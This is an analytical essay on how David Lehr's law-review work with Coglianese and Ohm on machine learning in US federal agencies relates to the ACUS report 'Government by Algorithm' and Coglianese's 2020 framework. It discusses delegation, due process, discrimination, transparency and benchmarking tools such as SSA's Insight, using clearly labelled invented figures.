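# David Lehr's influence on how US agencies govern their use of AI

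## What Lehr and Coglianese argued about machine learning in government

David Lehr co-wrote early legal scholarship on how US government agencies may use machine learning. Lehr wrote two law-review articles with Cary Coglianese, a professor of administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, and a third with the law professor Paul Ohm. "Playing with the Data", the article with Ohm, is about how developers build machine-learning systems. When the articles appeared, Lehr was first a research affiliate of the Penn Program on Regulation, which Coglianese directs, and then a law student at Yale. Nobody can now separate Lehr's share of the joint work from the co-authors'.

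In their two articles, Lehr and Coglianese examine whether existing law lets a federal agency use machine learning to help make its decisions, or to make them outright. Congress has given federal agencies the power to grant licences, pay benefits, inspect factories and write binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets how agencies make rules and decide individual cases, and how courts review those actions. Two federal bodies also influence how agencies use AI. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small agency, studies agency procedure and issues non-binding recommendations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memoranda that bind most executive agencies, including on their use of AI.

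Three kinds of evidence can connect Lehr's papers to policy documents. A document may cite one of the papers directly, or it may rely on another work that relies on them. The weakest evidence is a parallel, where the document makes a similar point but no citation or other link has been found. Parallels need particular caution because much of what Lehr and Coglianese wrote applies old law to new software. An official who demands that an agency give reasons for an algorithm's output may have learned that from the Administrative Procedure Act rather than from their papers. Even a direct citation shows only that the drafters knew of a paper, not that it changed what they wrote.

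### Software that supports a decision and software that makes it

Machine learning is software that derives a predictive rule from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, explain it through one of its oldest government uses, the reading of handwritten postcodes. The algorithm starts with images of digits and the correct label for each. It passes through them repeatedly and adjusts its rule to reduce its mistakes. The objective function is the mathematical statement of what it must maximise or minimise. In simplified form, with n images, it looks for the rule f that makes

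(1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the right digit, and the bracket counts 1 for every mistake. People choose this formula; the algorithm finds the rule.

Machine learning differs in three ways from the regressions that agencies have run for decades. First, no analyst decides in advance how the variables combine. Second, the results are hard to explain intuitively. A "random forest", for instance, averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, so inspecting one tree reveals little about the whole. Third, the output can trigger an action without human intervention. The article concerns systems that predict from data in this way, and its reasoning may or may not apply to language models, which generate text.

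Lehr and Coglianese think most government uses of machine learning raise no serious legal problem, because the software only supports a decision or because the law leaves the decision to the agency's discretion. In their pipeline safety example, a model scores pipelines for risk and the agency sends its inspectors to the riskiest. No one would have much basis to object, since the agency could lawfully have picked sites at random. But if the same score controlled a remote shut-off valve, the model would determine the outcome for a particular company, which they call "adjudicating by algorithm". A simple form of its counterpart, "rulemaking by robot", already exists in Los Angeles, where a learning system sets the traffic lights.

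More ambitious rulemaking would require more than prediction, because whether a rule is justified depends on what it would cause. Lehr and Coglianese suggest that a workplace-safety agency might simulate how employers would respond to several draft rules and let the software select the one that best meets the agency's stated goal. Officials would still have to write the drafts and define the goal, and they may not know enough about complex industries to build a realistic simulation. The legal analysis is about these determinative uses.

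### Delegation

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may delegate that power only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. Courts have applied this test loosely. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only during the New Deal, and it has upheld an instruction to act in the "public interest". Coglianese and Lehr argue that if courts accept a goal this vague, they should also accept the goal of a learning algorithm, which cannot run without an objective function that states its goal precisely.

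Courts have been much more hostile to Congress giving public power to private parties than to agencies. Lehr and Coglianese argue that algorithms don't raise the same concern, because private firms have interests of their own, whereas an algorithm optimises what officials specify. They liken it to a measuring instrument, since officials can reject its output, alter it or switch it off. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission build a private company's audience figures into its ownership rules, because the commission still judged what served the public interest.

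A second problem, subdelegation, is more likely to arise in practice. Statutes typically give authority to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator" and do not mention software, which raises the question of whether that official may delegate a decision to an algorithm. Lehr and Coglianese argued that the official may, since officials already rely on subordinates and on instruments such as thermometers while keeping final authority. They expected courts to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute on this point under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a judge would now decide independently whether a given statute permits the delegation.

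Lehr and Coglianese's argument depends on humans specifying the objective and keeping real control. They concede that in high-speed settings, such as rules for electronic trading, officials might be able to intervene only afterwards. Congress writes the intelligible principle, but when an agency subdelegates to an algorithm, someone at the agency writes the objective function, which can be precise and still be wrong under the statute. Lehr and Coglianese come close to raising this problem when they warn agencies against leaving the specification to junior analysts.

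### Due process

The government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away a protected interest, such as a benefit to which a person is entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required an oral hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it accepted a paper review for disability benefits and set out the test that courts still use, which weighs the private interest at stake; the risk that the current procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost.

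Machine learning does not change the first factor, and automation usually reduces costs, so Coglianese and Lehr think the second factor decides most cases. They see an advantage for algorithms here because developers can measure an algorithm's error rate on test data before anyone uses it. In *Mathews* the rate of reversal on appeal was 3.3 percent, and a later court accepted 4.4 percent. Courts have rejected rates of around 50 percent. Views on the rates in between are inconsistent. One court called 18.96 percent a slight risk, while a dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 11.67 percent as high. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an algorithm with an error rate below 5 percent would probably pass.

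In a hypothetical example, an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and the law protects the claimants' interest in being paid. Human officials get 10 percent of the claims wrong, and an algorithm gets 7 percent wrong. The algorithm reduces errors from 10,000 to 7,000 and is cheaper, so on those totals the balance seems to favour it.

But *Mathews* concerns wrongful deprivation, and the totals mix two kinds of mistake. They might break down like this:

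| Invented figures | Human officials | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly refused | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Claims wrongly paid | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| All errors | 10,000 | 7,000 |

The more accurate system now refuses 1,000 more people who deserved payment. Whether it is still better depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. If a refusal counts c times as heavily, the total harm is 5,000c + 5,000 for the human process and 6,000c + 1,000 for the algorithm. The totals are equal at c = 4, and above that the human process does less harm. Developers can build such a weight into many algorithms, but someone has to choose it, because it can't be derived from accuracy. Lehr and Coglianese point out that an agency could misuse the weight to bias the results.

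The gain in accuracy settles even less for one of the 6,000. That person cannot tell from it which entry in the file led to the refusal, or whether a human check on refusals would have caught the mistake at a tolerable cost, which is also part of the second *Mathews* factor. Lehr and Coglianese acknowledge that one can seldom tell why an algorithm made a particular prediction, and that few claimants or their lawyers could question the statistics. They mostly propose collective review of the system before it goes live, by independent experts, through peer review or in a public rulemaking. They also leave room for individual hearings on the data behind a single forecast, and suggest a delay before any deprivation takes effect so that people can ask for one. Without such hearings, expert reviewers could approve a good model and never notice a wrong diagnosis code in one person's record.

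The delay would also produce data on reversals, which Lehr and Coglianese want because the error rates in the court precedents are based on successful appeals rather than actual errors. Many people who wrongly lose never appeal, so a system with a measured error rate of 7 percent may be more accurate than one with a reversal rate of 5 percent.

### Discrimination

Under the Fifth Amendment, a federal agency violates equal protection only if it intends to discriminate; a disproportionate effect on one group is not enough. But courts apply heightened scrutiny whenever government classifies people by race or another protected trait, as an algorithm that takes race as an input would seem to do.

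Coglianese and Lehr argue that including race as a variable in a learning algorithm usually does not trigger heightened scrutiny. In the cases where the Supreme Court applied such scrutiny, membership of a group consistently helped or hurt. The University of Michigan, for instance, added twenty points to the applications of under-represented minorities. In a learning algorithm, the effect of race depends on its interaction with many other variables, so it may raise one person's score and lower that of another person of the same race. They say a court also cannot easily infer a bad motive from the decision to include race, since officials cannot know beforehand what effect it will have. Including it may even make predictions more accurate for a minority whose patterns differ from the majority's. Without heightened scrutiny, the agency needs only a rational link to a legitimate aim, which the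 objective function provides. Their argument applies only if the agency acts in good faith, without animus and without framing the objective in terms of the protected group.

This argument looks the least secure of the four. Lehr and Coglianese expect some judges to treat any use of race as suspect. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes that weighed race as one factor among many. Those programmes favoured particular groups, so the distinction still formally holds, but the decision gives little reason to expect the Court to make exceptions. The appeal to ignorance is also uncomfortable, because the less an agency understands its model, the better its defence. Lehr and Coglianese weaken that appeal further in a footnote, where they acknowledge that an analyst with a large, clean dataset could run the model with and without the variable to see what difference it makes.

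### Transparency

Under the APA, a court sets aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", so an agency must give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. The Freedom of Information Act separately entitles the public to many government records. Coglianese and Lehr discussed both duties in their 2017 article and then wrote a separate article about them. They credit a discussion at a 2018 Duke Law School conference on AI in the administrative state with prompting the second article (Coglianese and Lehr 2019).

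In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2018) distinguish two kinds of transparency. Fishbowl transparency is public access to what government holds and does, while reasoned transparency is government giving adequate reasons for its decisions. Coglianese had already drawn this distinction alone in 2009. They conclude that neither kind requires anything close to total openness. They argue that the opacity of machine learning mainly affects reasoned transparency, and that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

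The 2017 article sets out the legal basis for this. On fishbowl transparency, information law already exempts trade secrets and some law-enforcement material, so a contractor may be able to keep its optimisation method confidential while the agency publishes the objective. On giving reasons, courts have long reviewed agencies' computer models without understanding every calculation. They expect the agency to explain its assumptions and method and to take responsibility for the result. For a learning system, Coglianese and Lehr take that to mean disclosing the objective function, the optimisation method and the input variables. They also rely on *Baltimore Gas* (1983), in which the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That deference still applies after the end of *Chevron* because it concerns technical judgement, not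 the reading of statutes.

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) compares algorithms to thermometers. An official who fines a food company for storing fish too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. The equivalent for an algorithm is validation, in which officials and software decide the same randomly chosen cases and experts study the disagreements. The analogy works when there is an independent fact to check against, as when a second thermometer exposes a faulty first one. But whether a claimant is too disabled to work is partly a judgement, and a model that closely matches past officials' decisions may have copied their mistakes. Validation also gives people a reason to trust the system's decisions in general, but a claimant who is turned down wants to know the reason for that particular decision.

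In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) press harder for openness than Coglianese and Lehr, but they also find that releasing source code will usually be unnecessary. They insist that governments keep proper records of a model's objectives and validation, that contractors tell the agency how they developed the model, and that trade secrecy stay a narrow exception. Coglianese and Lehr think the law allows more secrecy, but they advise agencies to disclose more than it requires, including alternative models the agencies tried and rejected.

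### A lawful use may still be a bad one

In an easily overlooked part of their 2017 article, Coglianese and Lehr call for "measured optimism" and state that legality is "only one criterion" for judging these systems. They say an agency should still ask, case by case, whether the gain in accuracy justifies the cost, who should make the moral judgement about the acceptable ratio of one kind of error to another, and how the system would affect staff and human contact. They think unequal effects on different groups may be the most acute concern, even where the Constitution permits them. They also propose written guidance for agencies and suggest ACUS as one body that could produce it. Coglianese wrote a report on the subject for ACUS in 2020, without Lehr.

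### Does automation undercut the case for agencies?

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron challenge the basis of the argument. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and courts tolerate its delegation to agencies because a complex world needs expertise, discretion and quick adjustment that a legislature cannot provide. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up those qualities when it hands its judgement to software it does not understand. They ask why Congress should not then contract with the software vendor directly.

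Responding directly to Coglianese and Lehr, they doubt that an objective function resembles an intelligible principle addressed to officials. They also accuse them of confusing the legal test for delegation with the reasons behind it. A machine could pass the test even when those reasons no longer apply.

Their main example is from Arkansas, where in 2016 the state's human services department replaced nurses with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled residents needed. The algorithm recorded an amputee as having "no foot problems". Among the residents who sued, care fell by an average of 43 percent. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and a federal court stopped them from using it.

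The Arkansas case is damning, but it only partly applies to machine learning in federal agencies. Calo and Citron acknowledge that most of their examples come from state agencies, and they have to assume that federal automation follows the same pattern. The mystery did not come from machine learning either. According to trial testimony they quote, the algorithm was seventeen pages of code in a language any programmer could read. Coglianese and Lehr's case depends on competent officials specifying the system and staying in charge of it, and the Arkansas officials did not. An agency that could not manage this with readable code may well not do better with a random forest.

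In the 2021 essay, which Lehr did not write, Coglianese in effect answered Calo and Citron's article without naming it. He argues that automation can serve the values they fear it threatens. Expertise means getting things right, and the Department of Veterans Affairs adopted an algorithm to identify patients at risk of suicide because it outperformed experienced psychiatrists. Automation may also improve accountability, since software has no interests of its own to divert it from the goal officials set, while thousands of employees can drift from that goal. He also considers human judgement a weak benchmark. A 2011 study of one Social Security office found that some judges granted fewer than 10 percent of claims and others more than 90 percent, though the Social Security Administration sharply disputed parts of the study.

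Coglianese judges expertise by the accuracy of the result, while Calo and Citron look for people who understand a decision and can change course when it goes wrong. If an agency has trained, audited and validated its system, which is what Coglianese means by responsible use, accuracy answers much of their complaint. The essay does not establish how many agencies do this. Coglianese concedes that something would be missing even with responsible use, because the *Mathews* factors give almost no weight to being heard and an accurate system may still treat people coldly. He would have courts consider a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, since a human decision would bring back the errors of human judges along with their sympathy.

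## The 2020 report "Government by Algorithm"

Until 2020 nobody had counted how many federal agencies used machine learning, so legal arguments about it relied on hypothetical systems and a few notorious failures. ACUS commissioned a study to find out. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the largest agencies, examined seven closely and proposed reforms. The lead authors were David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford, Catherine Sharkey of New York University, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's Supreme Court. Stanford Law School (2020) credited 35 students with research assistance. A disclaimer states that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of ACUS, which issued its own advice, Statement #20, later that year.

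### What the survey found

The researchers started from an ACUS directory of about 300 federal bodies. They dropped most of those with fewer than 400 employees, along with military and intelligence organisations, which left 142. Between January and August 2019 they searched the web for each agency's name with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", searched the agency's own site, and drew on reports, testimony and press releases. They counted a use only if the agency had considered or adopted it for a core function, and they left out conventional statistics and hand-coded rules.

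"Government by Algorithm" found 157 uses of AI at 64 agencies, or 45 percent of those surveyed. About 7 percent of the agencies accounted for 70 percent of the uses. Only a third were fully in operation. Agency staff had built 84 of the 157 (53 percent), although much of the literature had concentrated on private contractors. Christopher Walker, who reviewed the report for the online law journal Jotwell (2020), noticed that most of the agencies experimenting with AI had substantial resources, while poorer ones, such as those dealing with immigration and veterans, seemed to be doing little.

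The team's computer scientists rated 12 percent of all the uses as high in technical sophistication. They found too little documentation to rate 61 percent of the uses. Among those they could rate, 31 percent were high.

These findings describe 2019 and are based on public sources. Engstrom and colleagues warn that non-public information might lead to different conclusions, and that some agencies may call ordinary statistics "machine learning" for the publicity. The recent breakthroughs they mention include BERT, a Google language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Agencies now publish official inventories of their AI uses under White House rules.

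The survey supports Lehr and Coglianese's view that most government uses of AI would raise no serious legal problem, often because the software only supports a human decision. Adjudication was the least common of the five purposes in the survey, and Engstrom and colleagues describe the adjudication tools they studied as far from full automation. Lehr and Coglianese gave most of their legal analysis to cases in which software determines the outcome, and those cases were still largely hypothetical.

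### Where Lehr's papers appear

The endnotes cite all three of Lehr's papers, in support of quite different points:

| Chapter and endnote | Paper | Point in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 16 | *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* | More powerful AI is pushing agencies towards full automation |
| Internal capacity, 28 | *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* | Algorithms contain legal and policy choices, some of them open to judicial review |
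| Transparency, 54 | *Playing with the Data* | Full disclosure of code and data may bring neither insight nor accountability |
| Transparency, 58 | *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* | An agency can describe in general terms what drives a model's predictions |
| Transparency, 71 | *Regulating by Robot* | Research on the relevant statutes is scarce and mostly superficial |

The case study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, also cites the transparency article. The case studies of border protection, Social Security and patents cite none of the three papers. Engstrom wrote or co-wrote every chapter that contains these citations, so the papers may have reached the report mainly through him.

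These are direct citations, but most only supply background, and none is attached to a proposed reform. Endnote 58 comes closest to adopting an idea, citing Lehr and Coglianese's view that a general explanation of the system can be a sufficient reason. "Government by Algorithm" presents this view as one school of thought. Others would limit agencies to simpler models that people can follow, even if the predictions are less accurate.

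Engstrom and colleagues do not choose between them, because the right amount of openness depends on the task. Publishing the code might make sense for disability benefits, where claimants have less scope to game the system, but publishing the SEC's code would help fraudsters avoid detection. Coglianese and Lehr also predicted that technical advances would keep making machine learning easier to explain. Engstrom and colleagues are more cautious. They see promise in the new techniques but point out how little anyone knew about why the most advanced neural networks work.

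### Finding the source of an error

*Playing with the Data* is the least focused on law of the three papers. Lehr and Ohm (2017) complain that legal scholars treat machine learning as a single thing and look mostly at the finished model. They divide the process into eight stages and call the first seven "playing with the data". Only the last, deployment, involves what they call the "running model". People make choices at every stage, and they make most of them before the software scores anyone.

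The Social Security case study includes an example of the choices, although Lehr and Ohm did not write about the tool involved. The Social Security Administration (SSA) wanted to find disability appeals that were likely to succeed so that it could deal with them sooner.

1. Defining the problem: SSA wants to find people who qualify, but the model predicts something slightly different, which is whether a judge will say yes.
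2. Collecting data: the model learns from past hearing decisions, so it picks up the habits of the judges who made them.
3. Cleaning the data: applicants describe their old jobs in free text, sometimes by hand, and medical records arrive as PDFs. Someone must convert this material or leave it out.
4. Reviewing summary statistics: analysts look for oddities, such as an impossible age, and decide whether to correct, keep or delete them.
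5. Partitioning the data: analysts set some cases aside for testing. If they pick them at random from old files, the test won't show how the model copes when claims change.
6. Selecting a model: SSA chose a simple method called naive Bayes.
7. Training the model: analysts adjust its settings and decide which kinds of mistake matter most.
8. Deploying the model: SSA moved promising cases up the queue but did not show the scores to adjudicators.

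The choice at stage six has consequences that a formula makes clear. With age and impairment as the inputs, naive Bayes calculates

P(grant | age, impairment) ∝ P(grant) × P(age | grant) × P(impairment | grant).

Multiplying the last two terms assumes that age and impairment are unrelated among claims with the same outcome. But older people tend to have different conditions from younger ones, so the model can count overlapping evidence twice and become overconfident.

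SSA's model predicted that 10 percent of cases would win in full, but reviewers granted significantly fewer. The gap could be due to double counting, unusually generous judges in the past decisions, or uncorrected errors in the impairment field, and each cause needs a different fix. Someone reading the finished code would find the formula but not the records that analysts deleted or the alternatives they rejected, which is why Lehr and Ohm's account fits Engstrom's warning about full disclosure.

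### Is "Regulating by Robot" superficial?

Endnote 71 lists *Regulating by Robot* as part of a criticism of existing scholarship, along with works by Danielle Citron and by Cuéllar, one of the report's lead authors. Engstrom argues that academics have concentrated on constitutional due process, and that the little research on the statutes governing agencies offers "mostly a surface-level tour" of the doctrines.

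Engstrom and Ho (2019) had made a similar complaint a few months earlier in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. They objected that both Coglianese and Lehr articles deal mostly with ways agencies might use machine learning, and that the 2017 article does not try to examine specific existing uses. In the abstract of their revised article, Engstrom and Ho (2020) presented the move beyond constitutional law more gently, as a task for the next generation of work.

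They prefer statutes because of how courts decide cases. Judges avoid ruling on a constitutional question if they can settle the dispute on another ground. A claimant who argues that an algorithm violated both due process and the APA will therefore probably get a ruling on the APA. Some basic questions about how the APA applies to algorithms are still open. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has set a clear standard or the agency has abandoned its duties. Engstrom and Ho find it unclear whether courts can review enforcement or adjudication algorithms at all. It is also unclear whether an algorithm counts as a "legislative rule", which an agency must normally publish in draft for public comment. As of 2019, no algorithm had gone through that process.

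The charge of superficiality is only partly fair. Lehr and Coglianese work through subdelegation, reason-giving and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, all of which depend on statutes. Engstrom's own chapter offers less on reason-giving. It raises but does not answer the question of whether courts will review algorithmic decisions lightly or take a "hard look".

The criticism is stronger on how a challenge would get into court. Lehr and Coglianese treat an agency's choice of whom to inspect as discretionary, and so something few people could contest. Engstrom examines how algorithms might change that. They could make enforcement harder to review, because nobody can reconstruct the reasoning. But an agency that writes its priorities into code also gives a judge something more definite to examine than the separate judgements of scattered staff. Lehr and Coglianese recommend public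 rulemaking as one way to vet a system, while Engstrom asks when the law should require it. The complaint about hypothetical examples is accurate, but Lehr and Coglianese had no government-wide survey in 2017.

In the report's chapter on bias, Ho is much less confident than Lehr and Coglianese that an algorithm can include race without triggering heightened scrutiny. The Supreme Court rejected the University of Michigan's use of fixed points for race in undergraduate admissions but allowed its law school to consider race as part of an individual assessment. Ho asks whether an algorithm with 1,000 variables makes an individual assessment or a mechanical one. Computer scientists increasingly advise developers to take protected traits into account to make a system fairer, and Ho sees that advice as on a "collision course" with equal protection law. The Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious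 admissions makes his warning more pressing.

### Public comment, an oversight board and benchmarking

Engstrom's chapter sets out three reforms that are not the main focus of Lehr's papers. One would amend the APA to require public comment on certain algorithms. Whether the requirement applies might depend on whether staff must use the tool, as a rough measure of how far it displaces their judgement.

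Another possible trigger is the score at which a tool flags someone. Suppose an enforcement tool rates firms from 0 to 1 for their risk of fraud. Flagging every firm above 0.5 will catch more offenders than flagging only those above 0.9, but will also put more innocent firms under suspicion. Choosing the cut-off requires deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other, and Engstrom thinks public comment may be most useful there. Lehr and Coglianese had also asked who should make that moral judgement, but the similarity alone does not show that they influenced Engstrom.

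Public comment works badly for software that keeps changing. The SEC trains one tool on investment advisers' disclosure forms and on past referrals to its enforcement staff. The model changes as referrals accumulate, so the SEC may end up using a different version from the one the public commented on. Engstrom and Ho also fear that requiring public comment on algorithms would slow agencies' adoption of modern technology.

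The report also suggests an oversight board of technologists, lawyers and agency representatives, either within each agency or over all of them. In their article, Engstrom and Ho describe such a board as a common but limited solution. They prefer what they call prospective benchmarking, in which an agency has people decide a random set of cases without the software and then compares the results.

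### Testing Social Security's Insight tool

Benchmarking can catch errors that go unnoticed in individual hearings. In 2016, claimants took almost 700,000 disability cases to the hearing stage at SSA. In 2017, the agency had about 1,660 administrative law judges, or roughly one for every 420 cases. If a faulty tool caused errors in 1 percent of the decisions, it would affect about 7,000 people a year, but each judge would see only about four of those cases. An appeal might correct one claimant's decision, but the tool would keep making the same error.

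The *Mathews* test has a similar weakness. Engstrom and colleagues cite Citron's argument that courts weigh the value of extra procedure for the person in front of them, and so may overlook what one expensive check of the software would save across thousands of cases. Lehr and Coglianese also favour reviewing a system as a whole, but mostly before agencies start using it, whereas a hold-out set lets agencies keep testing it afterwards.

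The report applies the idea to Insight, a program built mainly by Kurt Glaze, an SSA lawyer who became a programmer. Insight reads draft decisions and can raise more than 30 different "quality flags", but it does not decide claims. One flag might warn that the draft cites a regulation that does not exist, and another that the claimant could not physically do the job the draft suggests. SSA includes a flag only if it is more than 80 percent accurate.

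Staff had used Insight about 270,000 times, yet SSA had no good measure of whether it improved decisions. In internal reports, SSA credited it with saving time. When SSA's inspector general surveyed users, 80 percent found the flags accurate, but only 30 percent thought Insight sped up their work, and 35 percent said they had no way to send feedback. Comparing decisions made with and without Insight would not establish whether it improved them, because its use was partly voluntary and the people who chose it may already have been more careful.

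Random selection removes that problem. SSA would switch Insight off for a random set of cases, and staff would handle those in the old way. Suppose that experienced reviewers then check 1,000 decisions from each group, without knowing which is which, and find at most one error in each decision:

| Invented figures | Without Insight | With Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of a kind Insight flags | 80 | 30 |
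| Errors of other kinds | 40 | 70 |
| All errors | 120 | 100 |

The fall in total errors is encouraging but could be luck, since the standard error of that difference is about 14. The rise in other errors, from 40 to 70, is about three times its standard error and much harder to attribute to luck. It would suggest automation bias, meaning that staff trust the software too much, fixing whatever Insight flags and no longer looking for other errors. Engstrom and colleagues worry about this bias, which no single claimant's hearing could reveal.

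The test depends on having reviewers who can recognise a correct decision. SSA judges differ so widely in how often they grant claims that matching a human decision proves little by itself. Staff who work on both groups may also carry habits from one to the other, which would hide part of Insight's effect. An agency that fully automated a decision would have to keep enough people who still knew how to make it.

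The validation test in Coglianese's 2021 essay, which Lehr did not write, is similar, but the essay appeared a year after the report. If one influenced the other on this point, the report probably influenced Coglianese.

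## The Administrative Conference's advice to agencies since 2020

"Government by Algorithm" surveyed AI in federal agencies for ACUS and proposed some reforms, but it offered less help to an official deciding whether software should take over a job that people do now. Coglianese proposed a way to make that decision in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a December 2020 report that ACUS also commissioned. He describes existing government procedures as algorithms too, run by people who get tired, favour evidence that suits them and can hold only about four variables in mind at once. He therefore argues that an agency should ask whether a system would do better than its staff, not whether it would be free of error or bias.

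That is a reasonable standard, but an agency can apply it only if it knows how well its staff perform. SSA did not know how well its staff made the decisions that its Insight tool was meant to improve.

### What an agency should weigh

Coglianese considers three ways to compare a human process with a digital one. An agency could use the courts' *Mathews* test, but he thinks it would often come down to accuracy alone and so nearly always favour software. A full benefit-cost analysis would cover more, but the agency would have to put a monetary value on everything. He doubts that an agency could do this for a system that is more accurate overall but makes more harmful errors about a racial group that has historically suffered discrimination. He recommends a looser "multi-factor" analysis, in which officials list the criteria that matter and give each option a plus, a minus or a mixed rating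 on each.

Some tasks should never get that far. Besides staff and computing power, machine learning needs a goal that someone can write as mathematics. Suppose an agency wants accurate decisions and also wants similar error rates across racial groups. The software needs a single quantity to minimise, such as

E + λD,

where E is the percentage of decisions that are wrong, D is the gap between the groups' error rates in percentage points, and λ is the weight the agency puts on closing the gap. If one model has 5 percent errors and a gap of 4 points, it scores 5 + 4λ. A model with 6 percent errors and a gap of 1 point scores 6 + λ. The scores are equal when λ is one third, and above that the less accurate model is better. Coglianese's worry is that the statute may not supply λ and the public may not agree on it. Human officials make the same trade-off, but nobody has to write it down.

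A precise goal can also be the wrong one. Federal regulators once judged medicine packaging by how well it kept children out. Many adults also struggled to open the containers and left them open, so the regulators had to redefine their objective.

The agency also needs a large number of similar past cases. It may have enough X-rays of miners claiming black lung benefits. Asylum claims depend on whether someone has a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and those circumstances may vary too much for a model to learn from. Finally, the past cases have to resemble current ones. A model trained in ordinary years may forecast badly in a recession caused by a pandemic, though people may not forecast any better.

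If a task passes these tests, officials compare how well each option does the agency's job, how it treats the people directly affected and what it does to everyone else. One of Coglianese's examples, which he and Lehr had used before, is the licensing of commercial pilots. The ratings might look like this:

| Invented ratings | Human examiners | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | +/- | + |
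| Speed and cost | - | + |
| Consistency | +/- | + |
| Applicants' trust in the process | + | +/- |
| Safety of passengers | + | - |

The algorithm does better in the first three rows. It could still do worse on safety if it makes fewer mistakes overall but more of the kind that puts an unfit pilot in a cockpit. An agency might reasonably let the last row decide the matter, but the table doesn't give that row more weight than the others. Coglianese leaves officials to set priorities. He would let the Postal Service misdirect a few more letters in return for large savings, but he would not accept more safety risk on oil rigs for the same reason. The method makes a choice easier to inspect, but two agencies could fill in identical tables and choose differently.

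He then asks how likely the system is to lead to a lawsuit or public controversy. The risk rises with the stakes and with the software's role. An algorithm can be one input among several, set a default that a person may override, or make the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let a judge consider a risk score when sentencing a defendant because other factors independently supported the sentence. The stakes were high, but the score was only an input. By contrast, a chatbot that resets staff passwords without human help makes the final decision, but hardly anyone could be harmed.

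Coglianese accepts automation even when the stakes are high, and thinks high stakes may strengthen the case for it if the system is clearly better. But he wants evidence, and suggests running the software alongside human decision-makers for a while. He also wants agencies to evaluate a new system early, before they lose the people who know how to do the work.

Coglianese and Alicia Lai revised the framework in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022). Lai had already contributed heavily to the 2020 report's chapters on human error and the promise of machine learning. The revision makes adequate money, expertise and computing a fourth formal precondition. It also turns the discussion of legal and political risk into advice on justifying a system to courts, legislators and the public. It advises agencies to publish their validation data, consider outside audits, and be wary of contractors'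 sales pitches, because the agency will take the blame if the system fails. The 2020 report already recommended validation and public engagement, but the revision includes more on letting outsiders check the results.

### How much comes from Lehr's papers

The 2020 report cites Lehr's papers in 25 of its 344 footnotes. *Regulating by Robot* appears in 19 of them, the transparency article in eight and *Playing with the Data* in four, with some notes citing more than one. The citations are spread unevenly:

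| Part of the report | Notes citing Lehr | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5 | Definitions, and the claim that the law sets no intrinsic bar |
| I. Human decision-making | 0 | None |
| II. Promise and concerns | 12 | How machine learning works, agency examples, data, interpretability |
| III. Law | 6 | Delegation, transparency and the overall legal conclusion |
| IV. Framework | 2 | The pilot example, and disclosure terms in contracts |

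Coglianese also thanks Lehr and two other collaborators for "constructive contributions" to the project and related work. He does not say what Lehr contributed.

The legal chapter draws most clearly on Lehr's work. In it, Coglianese lists the 2017 and 2019 articles and two book chapters he wrote with Steven Appel, and says that some of this work forms a basis for the discussion. The chapter reaches the same conclusion as the articles on delegation, due process, transparency and equal protection, and it ends by quoting *Regulating by Robot*. Someone at ACUS who read only this chapter would have learned the main legal argument Lehr helped make.

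However, they would have got a simpler version of it. The chapter discusses the constitutional limits on Congress but leaves out subdelegation by officials to software, the more practical problem for most agencies. It also omits the court precedents on error rates and the suggestion of individual hearings on the data behind a forecast. Its discussion of due process mostly covers the *Mathews* test and public scrutiny of a system's design.

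Coglianese is more confident about equal protection than he and Lehr were. He writes that classification by group membership "will likely never be provable with algorithms". Earlier in the same report, he argues that biased software is easier to catch than biased people, because finding discrimination "merely requires feeding it data and observing its behavior". Both claims can be true, since an audit may reveal unequal results without revealing a motive. But a claimant who could have the model run with and without race, a test he and Lehr acknowledged in 2017, would have a better chance than the 2020 chapter suggests.

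Privacy is the chapter's main addition. Federal law already limits how agencies keep and share personal records and requires them to assess the privacy risks of new technology. Coglianese sees one danger distinctive to machine learning, its ability to combine harmless-looking data to infer something private, such as a person's sexual orientation. He answers that courts can already strike down such misuse as arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. That remedy helps only if the person finds out about the misuse.

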